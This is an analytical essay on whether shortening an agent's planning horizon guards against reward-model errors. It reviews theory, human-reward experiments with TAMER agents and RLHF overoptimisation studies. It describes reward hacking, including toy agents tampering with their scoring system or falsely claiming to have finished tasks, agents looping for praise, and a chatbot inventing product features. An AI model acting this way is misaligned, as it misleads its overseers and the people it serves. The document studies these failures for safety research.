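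### Does a longer horizon allow more policies?

The explanation for these results depends on |Π| growing with γ. Jiang and colleagues proved this growth only for a fixed reward, and warned that the result fails if the reward can vary too. In inverse reinforcement learning, the reward has to vary because the learner is trying to find it.

Xu and colleagues try to avoid the problem by considering only rewards for which each state has a single action with the highest immediate reward. They explain in a footnote that without some restriction, any policy could be optimal.

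The restriction is not enough. For any policy, we can set the reward to 1 for the action it chooses in each state and 0 for every other action. Each state then has a single best action, as required. The policy earns 1 at every step, the most possible under this reward, so it is optimal at every γ from 0 to 0.99. This holds for any transition probabilities. By the paper's definition, |Π| is therefore always |A|^|S|, the total number of policies, and lowering γ rules none of them out.

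The paper claims that |Π| is 1 at γ = 0, but its proof considers a single fixed reward, while the definition counts policies that are optimal under any allowed reward. For γ near 1, the paper claims that |Π| is at least |S| · (|A|−1)^(|S|−1), but its proof chooses the transition probabilities, which the definition holds fixed. This lower bound still holds because |Π| counts every policy, but it also holds at γ = 0.

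Even with |Π| constant, the factor H² would make the estimation term rise with the horizon. However, only one of the two factors of H is justified, the one that reflects how reward error adds up over the planning horizon. The other comes from the upper limit on the reward error, which Xu and colleagues first derive as R_max · H_eval and later replace with R_max · H. If the original limit is kept and |Π| is constant, the estimation term is proportional to H. The total is then linear in H, so it is lowest at either the shortest or the longest horizon.

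The effect of more data is also uncertain because the main text and the appendix contradict each other. In the main text, the loss from estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The derivation in the appendix gives a bound that grows with √N, along with an attempt to explain why this is not a problem.

The theorem's definition of error matters more for a flawed reward model. It defines error as the distance between the true reward and the nearest reward that fits the examples. The theorem assumes that the expert never makes a mistake, so the true reward, combined with the expert's own discount factor, always fits. This distance is therefore zero however few examples there are. In practice, the error depends on which of the many fitting rewards the algorithm picks, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this error may differ from the one they bound. The theorem doesn't cover an expert,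 or a group of raters, whose behaviour is consistently misleading.

The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They suggest that a shorter horizon can help a learner imitate a competent expert from few examples, so here too the shorter horizon compensates for scarce data.

### Using a reward at a different horizon

Xu and colleagues recommend learning the reward and the discount factor together, but Skalse and Abate (2024) give a reason for caution about the result. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they proved that any error in the learner's assumed discount factor, however small, can lead it to infer a reward very different from the true one. They measured the difference on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rewards rank all policies in the same order. If the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the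 difference cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a level at which the two rewards are almost unrelated.

For example, suppose the inferred reward contains a spurious bonus of 99 for entering a room and a spurious penalty of 100 for leaving it on the next step. At γ = 0.99, the pair is worth 99 − 0.99 × 100 = 0, so it doesn't change what an expert with that discount factor would do and can't be detected from the demonstrations. At γ = 0.98 the pair is worth 1, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 9. If the bonus and penalty were a thousand times larger, even a tiny difference in γ would matter.

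The theorem is about the worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some rewards in advance might avoid that case. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a longer treatment, also finds that a small error in γ does not guarantee a small error in the reward.

Shortening the horizon as a hedge can therefore make a harmless error in the reward model harmful. If the model contains a bonus and penalty like these, an agent trained on it at γ = 0.99 gains nothing by entering the room, but one trained at γ = 0.9 has a reason to keep going in and out.

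### A bound for errors that do not average out

We can derive a bound for systematic errors directly. Suppose the reward model's score for any action in any state is wrong by at most ε, and more data would not reduce this error. Suppose also that true rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that the agent knows the transition probabilities exactly.

Start with the policy that is best over the evaluation horizon. Measured over the planning horizon instead, its value falls by at most R_max · (H_eval − H), the most reward that heavier discounting can remove. The agent, however, plans with the wrong reward. An error of up to ε at every step can change a policy's total score by up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is εH. The best policy may score εH too low and another policy εH too high, so the agent may choose a policy that is up to 2εH worse. Measuring the chosen policy over the full evaluation horizon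 again can only raise its value, because true rewards are never negative. Therefore,

loss ≤ R_max · (H_eval − H) + 2εH

Xu and colleagues prove the same inequality as a step toward their main theorem, using two results adapted from Jiang and colleagues. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows with a one-step example that the factor of 2 is necessary. If two actions are really worth 2ε and 0 but both score ε, a planner that breaks the tie in favor of the worse one loses 2ε.

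Lengthening the planning horizon by one step lowers the first part of this bound by R_max and raises the second part by 2ε. The bound therefore falls as the planning horizon grows whenever ε is less than R_max/2. The table gives the bound for R_max = 1 and an evaluation horizon of 100 steps.

| Planning horizon H | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 100 | 100.4 |
| 10 | 92 | 100 | 104 |
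| 50 | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| 100 | 20 | 100 | 140 |

With ε = 0.1, the bound is lowest at the full horizon. With ε = 0.7, it is lowest at the shortest one, but every value in that column is above 100, the most any policy could lose. The same is true whenever ε is greater than R_max/2. A reward model with that much error would also be close to useless, since one that gave every action a score of R_max/2 would never be wrong by more than R_max/2. This bound therefore gives no reason to shorten the horizon.

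The result differs from that of Jiang and colleagues because reward errors build up more slowly than transition errors. Zhu and colleagues compared the two for undiscounted runs of H steps. If each reward is off by at most ε, the estimated value of a policy is off by at most εH. If the transition probabilities are off by at most p, the estimate can be off by up to p · R_max · H(H−1)/2, because a single wrong transition can change all the rewards that follow. Cutting the run from 100 steps to 10 divides the first limit by 10 and the second by 110. Shortening the horizon therefore reduces the error from wrong transitions much faster than it gives up real reward, but it reduces the error from wrong rewards only about as fast as it gives up real reward.

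A large error in the estimated value does not always lead to a bad choice. Zhu and colleagues note that a reward model that overrates everything by ε produces the largest possible error, εH. But if all runs have the same length, this adds the same amount to every policy's score and doesn't change which one is best.

### What a worst-case bound leaves open

The bound limits only the worst-case loss, so shortening the horizon can still help in some cases. Suppose one policy truly earns 0.5 at every step and the reward model scores it correctly. Another truly earns 0.45 at every step, but the reward model scores it correctly only for the first 20 steps and at 0.55 after that. The error is never more than 0.1. At γ = 0.99, the worse policy scores 53.2 against 50, so the agent chooses it and loses 5 in true value. At γ = 0.9, it scores 4.6 against 5, so the agent chooses the better policy. Shortening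 the horizon from 100 steps to 10 removes the loss, even though the bound rises from 20 to 92.

In their earlier work on approximate planning, *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, Petrik and Scherrer found that an artificially low discount factor γ could greatly improve results on some problems, including Tetris. The standard error bounds can also fall when γ is lower, but Petrik and Scherrer showed that these bounds are loose, so their decrease does not fully explain the improvement.

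Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect of optimising a wrong reward in small simulated problems. They generated pairs of random rewards, treated one of each pair as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to create wrong rewards at different distances from it. They then optimised each wrong reward harder and harder by allowing the policy less randomness. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose at first and then fell, the pattern of overoptimisation.

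To test the effect of γ, they created random problems with 8 to 64 states and 2 to 16 actions and drew γ at random between 0 and 1. They measured the fall in true reward from its peak as a share of the gap between the worst and best policies. The fall was slightly smaller for short-sighted agents, at about 0.3% on the fitted line when γ = 0 and 1.0% when γ = 1. Its correlation with γ was 0.07, compared with 0.29 for the distance between the wrong and true rewards. Differences in γ accounted for no more than about 1% of the variation.

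Even this small effect is not quite evidence for the hedge. Karwowski and colleagues used the same γ to train each policy and to calculate its true return, so a short-sighted agent that avoided overoptimisation but missed a large reward ten steps away would have lost little measured return. The rewards were also random, so nothing in these problems made errors more common in the distant future than in the near future.

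### Delayed hacks and immediate hacks

Whether a shorter horizon helps depends on when the reward model's errors pay off. Suppose an agent can do honest work, which earns a score of 1 at every step for as long as the run lasts. It can instead tamper with the scoring system. This takes five steps, during which it scores 0, and then gives it a score of 3 at every step. The total scores are

honest work: 1/(1−γ)

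tampering: 3γ⁵/(1−γ)

Tampering scores higher when 3γ⁵ > 1, that is, when γ is above about 0.803. A planning horizon of five steps or less therefore prevents it.

Now suppose the agent can spend the same five steps building a tool that makes its honest work three times as productive. Building the tool yields the same scores at the same times as tampering, so any γ that makes the agent reject tampering also makes it reject the tool. Over 100 steps, honest work without the tool is worth 100, and building the tool first is worth about 285. If tampering produces nothing of value, its true worth is 0. Shortening the horizon therefore gains 100 where the agent would have tampered and loses 185 where it would have built the tool.

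Another hack pays at once. The agent claims to have finished a task that it has barely begun, which scores 2 more than honest work immediately. The unfinished task then causes problems that lower its score by 0.4 at every later step. Compared with honest work, the false claim is worth

2 − 0.4γ/(1−γ)

This is positive when γ is below about 0.833. A short horizon therefore makes the hack attractive, because the agent gives too little weight to the later costs. The table shows the total score for each choice.

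| γ | Honest work | Tampering | False claim | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | False claim |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.19 | 3.6 | False claim |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.9 | 5.4 | False claim |
| 0.82 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 | Tampering |
| 0.9 | 10 | 17.7 | 8.4 | Tampering |
| 0.99 | 100 | 285 | 62 | Tampering |

No single γ stops both hacks. Stopping the tampering requires a γ below 0.803, and stopping the false claim requires one above 0.833. Between those values, both hacks score higher than honest work. A developer who noticed the tampering and lowered γ from 0.99 to 0.8 would stop it, but the agent would start making false claims instead.

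A longer horizon stops the false claim only because the reward model penalizes the later problems. If it didn't, the false claim would lead by 2 at every γ. This is the case for the chatbot that invents a television's features to get a good rating at the end of the chat, and the later evidence on chatbots includes other hacks that are rewarded immediately.

A hard cut-off can do better than discounting in this example. If the agent counts exactly the next seven rewards in full, honest work scores 7, the false claim 6.6 and tampering 6. This ranking depends on the numbers. If the reward for tampering were 4 per step instead of 3, tampering would score 8 and beat honest work. The window also has to move forward with the agent. If every run ends after seven steps, an agent that has worked honestly for two steps has five rewards left, and the false claim scores 5.4 while honest work scores 5.

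Discounting works well when hacks take longer than useful plans to raise the score. An action that scores 0 for d steps and then m per step beats honest work when γ is above m^(−1/d). If tampering took 50 steps instead of five, it would beat honest work only when γ is above about 0.978. Any γ between 0.803 and 0.978 would then prevent tampering and still let the agent build its tool. If the tool took 50 steps and tampering only five, every γ high enough for the agent to build the tool would also make tampering worthwhile.

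## Agents trained by people pressing reward and punishment keys

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) varied the discount factor with reward models learned from real people, rather than the invented rewards used in the tampering and false-claim examples. People trained simple agents by pressing one key for reward and another for punishment. Short-sighted agents usually learned the task, while far-sighted ones often collected more reward without ever finishing it. Changing the task's format let far-sighted agents succeed too.

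### From key presses to a reward model

The reward models came from TAMER, a method that Knox and Stone (2009) introduced in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. A person watches the agent and judges what it does by pressing reward and punishment keys. The agent learns only from these key presses, not from a programmed score.

Each press counts as 1 or −1, and people can press repeatedly to send a stronger signal. Because people react late, TAMER links each press to what the agent was doing slightly earlier, between 0.15 and 0.4 seconds before the press in the grid-world studies described below. If two of the agent's steps overlap that window, they share the credit. The program then adjusts the reward model so that its prediction for each step moves a little towards that step's total credit. The grid-world model also generalised slightly, so feedback about one square changed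 the predictions for neighbouring squares.

The original version of TAMER always takes the action with the highest predicted immediate reward, which is the same as setting γ = 0, a planning horizon of one step. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a key, so the agent doesn't need to add up later rewards.

Other researchers who trained agents this way had also chosen short horizons, apparently without noticing the pattern. Their discount factors were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, whereas researchers who program the reward rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99, but its steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept 13% of its weight.

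### Why a far-sighted agent avoids the goal

People tend to give more reward than punishment. Knox and Stone checked the records of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 27 on Tetris and 19 on a driving task. Forty-five gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The 45 included the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game.

In a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal, a trainer's rewards can make it more valuable for the agent to avoid the goal. Suppose the agent can walk in a circle back to where it started, and the trainer's rewards and punishments along the way add up to a positive total. Knox and Stone call such a loop a positive circuit. The agent can repeat the loop indefinitely and collect the same total each time, while reaching the goal earns a reward once and ends the run. Without discounting (γ = 1), endless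 laps are worth an infinite amount, which is more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

The problem remains when γ is slightly below 1. If a loop earns an average of 0.5 per step, then at γ = 0.99 it is worth about 0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50. An agent standing next to the goal would finish only if the last step earned more than 50. Each key press counts as 1, so the trainer would have to press the reward key more than 50 times for a single step, which lasted 0.8 seconds in the grid world. At γ = 0.9 the loop is worth 5, and at γ = 0 only the next step's reward counts.

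Circling is a form of reward hacking that can happen even when the trainer correctly gives the right step more reward than the wrong one in every square. The mistake comes from adding these rewards together, as if a trainer who praises good steps wanted as many of them as possible.

### Nineteen reward models in a driving task

In 2012, Knox and Stone tested this in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, using the 19 reward models from the driving task. In this task, known as mountain car, a simulated car has to rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They kept each reward model fixed and trained new agents on it with 15 values of γ, from 0 to 1. Each agent had 4,000 attempts of at most 400 steps, and they measured its results over the last 500 attempts.

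At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in those 500 attempts with any of the 19 reward models, the worst possible performance. At γ = 0.99, it never reached the top with 18 of the 19. The researchers watched agents trained at γ = 1 on five of the reward models, and all five were going round in circles.

The agents had learned what the reward models rewarded. With every reward model, the agent collected more predicted human reward per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. For 16 of the 19 models, agents earned more predicted reward at every value of γ that led to complete failure than at any value that led to a better result. Agents trained at γ = 1 often did well at first and then collapsed, which resembles overoptimisation. The true measure of performance was the time taken to reach the top, which the agents never saw.

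A weakness of this test is that the 19 people had originally trained agents with γ = 0 and had probably adapted to agents that responded only to immediate reward. People training a far-sighted agent might have given different feedback.

### Live trainers in a grid world

Knox and Stone therefore ran a second study in which people trained agents that were already using the discount factor being tested. The task was a maze of 30 squares with a shortest route of 19 steps from start to goal. The agent recalculated the value of every square about 40 times per step, so it quickly found nearly the best behaviour under the current reward model. This made poor planning an unlikely cause of its failures.

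The researchers randomly assigned each trainer a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. After they removed faulty records and people who gave too little feedback, 42 trainers remained. Training stopped once the agent reached the goal five times or took 300 steps. Success fell as γ rose. Agents with γ = 0 were significantly more likely to reach the goal all five times than those with γ = 0.9 or γ = 1, but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not significant. With only 7 to 10 trainers for each value, the study could detect only large differences.

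At every γ, the agents that never reached the goal had received a more positive mix of feedback than all the agents that did. The trainers adapted their feedback, as the researchers had suspected. Everyone training an agent with γ = 0 gave mostly positive reward, while most people training agents with γ = 0.99 or 1 gave mostly negative reward. One person training a γ = 0.9 agent noticed that it hardly responded to reward and wrote that only the punishment key worked.

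After training, the researchers searched the 42 reward models for loops with a positive total reward and found at least one in 35 of them. The seven without such a loop all came from people training agents with γ of 0.7 or higher. All ten reward models from the γ = 0 group therefore had one, even though this group had the most successful agents. The short horizon kept the agents from acting on the flaw but did not produce better reward models, so raising γ later would have exposed it.

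### Rewarding each good step

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) found the same pattern in a different task. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, they asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. People rated single moves on a scale from an electric shock to a few treats. The researchers then added up each person's ratings for a loop in which the dog walks along the path, cuts back through the garden and starts again. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people.

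Ho, Cushman and colleagues analysed these ratings again in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019) and showed that feedback can lead an agent into a loop even without a general bias towards reward. The average rating was close to zero, yet the feedback of 38 people would have led an agent with γ = 0.99 into a loop. Most of them also understood how rewards and punishments add up, since 35 said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

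Ho and colleagues then had 180 people train dogs that learned as they went. Some dogs tried to maximise total reward, and others treated each rating as a hint about whether the move was correct. People could teach the whole task to the dogs that treated ratings as hints. The reward-maximising dogs learned to stay on the path but did not reliably go into the house, because their trainers kept rewarding the steps along the way. Both kinds could learn the task from a simulated trainer that gave a large reward for entering the house, none for the earlier steps and punishments for wrong turns.

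Stopping each run after a fixed number of steps limits the circling but doesn't remove the incentive for it. The path to the house took four steps. Ho and colleagues point out that a dog planning six steps ahead could use the two spare steps to walk back and forth for extra praise and then enter the house. With ten steps, it had time for a lap through the garden.

### Letting the task continue

*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) repeated the grid-world study with one change. When the agent reached the goal, it returned to the start and the task continued instead of ending, so rewards from the next trip also counted towards the decision to finish the current one.

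For example, suppose the trainer gives a reward of 1 for every correct step, including the last, and a loop earns 0.5 per step. The table shows what each choice is worth to an agent one step from the goal.

| γ | Keep circling | Finish, and the run ends | Finish, and start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 1 | 100 |

If the run ends at the goal, circling is better than finishing for any γ above 0.5, but if the agent starts again, finishing is better at every γ in the table. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best if the task never ends or if all runs have the same length. Otherwise, the extra amount favours policies that take longer. A trainer's general generosity therefore does harm only when the task can end.

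The results fitted this explanation. Agents trained by 107 people succeeded about equally often at γ = 0, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and the share that reached the goal all five times was highest at 0.99. Agents did worse only at γ = 1, as expected in a task that never ends, because the undiscounted total reward can be infinite. Knox and Stone describe the agents with γ = 0.99 as the first known case of successful far-sighted learning from human reward.

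The original problem was that people judged individual steps in a task where success stopped the rewards. A short horizon avoided the consequences of this mismatch and restarting the task removed it, though the human feedback was no more accurate than before.

Restarting the task does not fix every positive circuit. If a circuit earns more per step than the route to the goal, a far-sighted agent will still prefer the circuit. In the dog study, a group of 16 of the 39 people generally rewarded any step onto the path, even one in the wrong direction. With feedback like that, walking back and forth can earn as much per step as heading for the house. Restarting the task would then help only if entering the house earned extra reward. A planning horizon of one step would not help, because the agent would have no reason to prefer a step forward to a step back.

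### What the short-sighted agents could not do

Agents with several values of γ could now learn the same task, so Knox and Stone could examine the disadvantages of a short horizon. They tested the agents that had reached the goal five times during training, without giving them further feedback.

In one test, the agents started from each of ten squares off the usual route. Those with higher discount factors generally reached the goal within 100 steps more often. Of the 19 successful agents with γ = 0.99, 18 reached it from all ten squares. Agents with different discount factors may have visited these squares more or less often during training, which could explain some of the difference.

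The other test blocked the usual route near the goal, leaving a longer way round. Nine of the 19 agents with γ = 0.99 found it, compared with one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at γ = 0 or 0.7. The short-sighted agents had learned which step to take in familiar squares, while some of the far-sighted ones had learned enough about where the reward lay to plan a new route. Keeping the original format and relying on γ = 0 would have left agents without this ability, even though restarting the task could solve the same problem.

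### Larger tasks and failure states

The grid-world agent could update its estimates for all 30 squares many times per step. This is impossible in a large task, so most practical methods concentrate on situations the agent can soon reach. To test whether the remedy still worked, Knox and Stone replaced the full updates with a search over possible 40-step futures from the agent's current square, keeping γ at 0.99.

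Even when the task restarted at the goal, these agents did much worse. They took an average of 272 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for agents that updated every square. The researchers suspect that generous feedback was again responsible. All estimates began at zero, so rewards made the squares near the agent look better than distant ones it had not yet considered. The agent stayed nearby, so the trainer had no chance to reward it for steps closer to the goal.

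With this limited search, restarting the task no longer clearly improved overall success. Restarting may have made good behaviour more stable, but the samples are too small to be sure. Among agents that had completed the shortest route early in training, 4 of 11 later got worse when the task restarted, compared with 7 of 9 when it ended at the goal.

Knox and Stone also reused the 19 reward models from the driving task with an agent whose updates were similarly limited. Restarting the task helped at every γ from 0.3 upwards, and at γ = 0.99 it shortened attempts by an average of 153 steps. Performance still fell steadily as γ rose above 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9. The agent did best at γ = 0.7, where it was about 8 steps faster than at γ = 0, but this difference was not statistically significant.

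Another grid-world study added a pit that was closer to the start than the goal was. In the original maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because the agent would then head for the goal to make the punishment stop. With the pit added, the same feedback would send the agent into the pit. As before, agents that updated every square at γ = 0.99 got clearly better results when the task restarted at the goal or the pit than when it ended there.

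When the task ended at the goal, agents with the limited search reached it ten times more often than agents with full updates. Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. A poor search can thus protect against a flawed reward much as a short horizon does, although the protection would disappear if the search improved.

For tasks with a goal, they recommended either using a short horizon or letting the task continue. For applications at the time, they favoured the short horizon because they had no good solution for limited updates. They reserved far-sighted agents for research, where they expected the greatest long-term benefits. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) still describes positive circuits as a risk for robots that people train with TAMER.

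### The same problem with comparisons

Reward models learned from comparisons can also create positive circuits. Under the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons of equal-length clips cannot establish whether a typical step should score slightly above or below zero. If runs can vary in length, that arbitrary sign can determine whether the agent tries to finish or keeps going.

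Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied this in small grid worlds with simulated raters. They assumed that raters judge how good each decision was, rather than adding up the rewards in a clip. A perfect model of such judgements gives the best action in every state a score of 0 and all worse actions a negative score. No loop can then have a positive total, and changing γ does not change the best policy. Even a planning horizon of one step is enough to find the best policy, because each score already takes the action's later consequences into account.

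A model learned from limited data contains errors, so the best action may score above or below zero. An agent that plans without discounting never finishes if any loop has a positive total, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total, even in a task where it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared this kind of agent with one that took the highest-scoring action at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better.

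One partial remedy is to include clips that continue after the task ends and fix the reward for those extra steps at zero, which gives the other scores a reference point. In the experiments, this moved the best action's score closer to zero but not all the way, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the task often remains. Language models can face a similar problem when training adds up a score for every step of a written solution, because the model can change how many steps it writes.

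## Chatbots trained on one response at a time

Developers who train chatbots on human preferences already use a very short planning horizon. The chatbot receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one score from the reward model, and then the episode ends. Liu and colleagues note that many of these methods treat the task as a contextual bandit, a simplified form of reinforcement learning in which an action earns a reward but doesn't affect what the agent faces next. The prompt is the state, the entire response is a single action, and training maximises the average score over independent prompts. This objective doesn't include later rewards, so a response gets no credit for its effects on the rest of the conversation or on later conversations.

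Some of the best-documented cases of overoptimisation come from training chatbots on one response at a time, so a short planning horizon is not enough to prevent reward hacking.

### Why developers rarely discount tokens

A chatbot writes its response one token at a time, so developers can also treat each token as an action. The reward model usually scores only the finished response, so the reward arrives with the last token. Developers usually set γ = 1 across the response, which gives every token full credit for the score.

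Lowering γ would mainly change the length of responses. At γ = 0.99, the final score is discounted to 37% of its value at the first token of a 100-token response, and to 5% at the first token of a 300-token response. A score of 2 would count as 0.74 in the short response and 0.10 in the long one, and a score of −2 as −0.74 and −0.10. Training would therefore favour short responses when scores are positive and long ones when scores are negative. Because reward models trained on comparisons have an arbitrary zero point, whether the chatbot becomes terse or long-winded could be a matter of chance.

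For responses of equal length, discounting multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves their order unchanged. A response that ranks first because the reward model overrates it still ranks first. At γ = 0, only the last token would get any credit, which would leave almost no signal for training.

### How the true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of tests they needed, so they treated the score from a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true reward and called it the gold score. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses according to which response had the higher gold score, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.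 Finally, they optimised a chatbot against each small model and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which the chatbot writes n separate responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n selection doesn't retrain the chatbot, pass credit from one action to another, or involve planning.

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small reward model's score went on rising. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the chatbot's behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of responses before and after optimisation. For best-of-n selection it equals ln n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.4 for ten responses, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the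 improvement in gold score:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results with up to 1,000 responses, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

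Larger reward models had a lower β, so the gold score took longer to fall. Training reward models on more comparisons generally helped too, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation because its gold score started higher. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller chatbot's.

One example of what happens to individual responses comes from an experiment with a 12-million-parameter reward model, where the prompt was a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water.

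| Responses to choose from | Answer with the highest score | Reward model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The reward model picked the right answer from ten responses, but from a hundred it picked a wrong one that it scored much higher. The gold score doesn't fall steadily for a single question, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold score also ranks the wrong answer, a pothole, above the right one, a sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture this second kind of error, a mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

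### Two kinds of error in a single score

Random noise in the reward model explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the reward model's score. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both following a bell curve. Among responses that score 2 points above average, the expected true gain is

2 × Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, the gain is 1 point. With noise of this kind, picking higher-scoring responses always improves the true reward, but by less than the scores suggest.

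Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in all the training examples, the reward model may have learned that longer is always better, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in those examples. Both kinds of error affect the score of a single response, so neither depends on rewards that come later.

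### Overoptimisation in later work

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this does not prevent overoptimisation. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also described these methods, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true reward. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence but did not reduce overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

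Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average improvement over the starting chatbot is at most

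σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

The first quantity in the brackets, K, limits the gain because a chatbot that has hardly changed cannot have improved much. The second limits it because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the data contain no information about others. Once K exceeds the second quantity, moving further from the starting chatbot cannot raise the limit. If p = 1, this happens at a KL divergence of about 7 with 600 comparisons and about 13 with 300,000. Multiplying the data by 500 therefore raises the limit by only 37%.

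Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score each reward model reached grew in line with √(ln M), which accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. When about a third of the labels were flipped at random, √(ln M) still accounted for about 95%. They found similar results for an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which they calculated by reweighting the same responses. They did not train a chatbot with reinforcement learning or use human ratings.

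In these formulas, the gain depends on how good the reward model is, how much data it learned from and how far optimisation has gone, but not on the planning horizon.

### Hedges that work on single responses

Some other hedges can reduce the harm from an overrated response even when training considers only that response. The most common is a penalty for drifting from the starting chatbot. It subtracts τ times the KL divergence between the trained and starting chatbots from the average score. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, this penalty worked much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the chatbot had moved, regardless of the size of the penalty, although they warn that other training settings might give a different result.

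To stop early, a developer must know roughly where the true reward peaks, which is hard because training doesn't measure the true reward. Aouad and colleagues' rule gives a rough idea of how much drift a data set can support. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also describes warning signs that developers can monitor during training, and methods that limit the search in best-of-n selection before it reaches responses that exploit the reward model.

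Developers can also collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes and train a new reward model on them. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit by splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score is

k · (d/k) · (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d) + βd ln k

The new comparisons add βd ln k. They reduce errors from unfamiliar responses but leave the loss from noise unchanged. This is a calculation from the fitted curve that Gao and colleagues did not test.

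An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so a response has to score well with more than one of them. This helps most when the models make different mistakes. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), ensembles work better when their members come from separate pretraining runs (the first, general stage of training) than when they differ only in the later stage of training. Even then they don't eliminate reward hacking, because all the members share some failures. The paper also cites an experiment in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to the reward models' errors.

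Training can lower the reward wherever it seems unreliable, instead of averaging the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) did this when an ensemble's value estimates disagreed or when raters gave different scores. "Discounting" here means reducing rewards by how uncertain they are, not by how far in the future they are. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in grid worlds and simulated robots, but the tests used simulated raters and no chatbots. The method assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where they are most uncertain. If every rater prefers long answers, they don't disagree, so the method leaves the reward for long answers almost unchanged.

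### Ratings given before the outcome

The errors described so far come from reward models that learned imperfectly from comparisons. The comparisons themselves can also be misleading if raters make them too early. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, for example, a chatbot rated at the end of each chat learned to invent product features.

Each case offered three products from one of ten categories, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see the full list, but the customer had to ask about it. A large language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and compared pairs of conversations. It compared them either at the end of the chat or after a simulation had shown whether the purchase met the customer's requirement. The researchers call the second kind hindsight feedback. They trained each chatbot on 10,000 comparisons.

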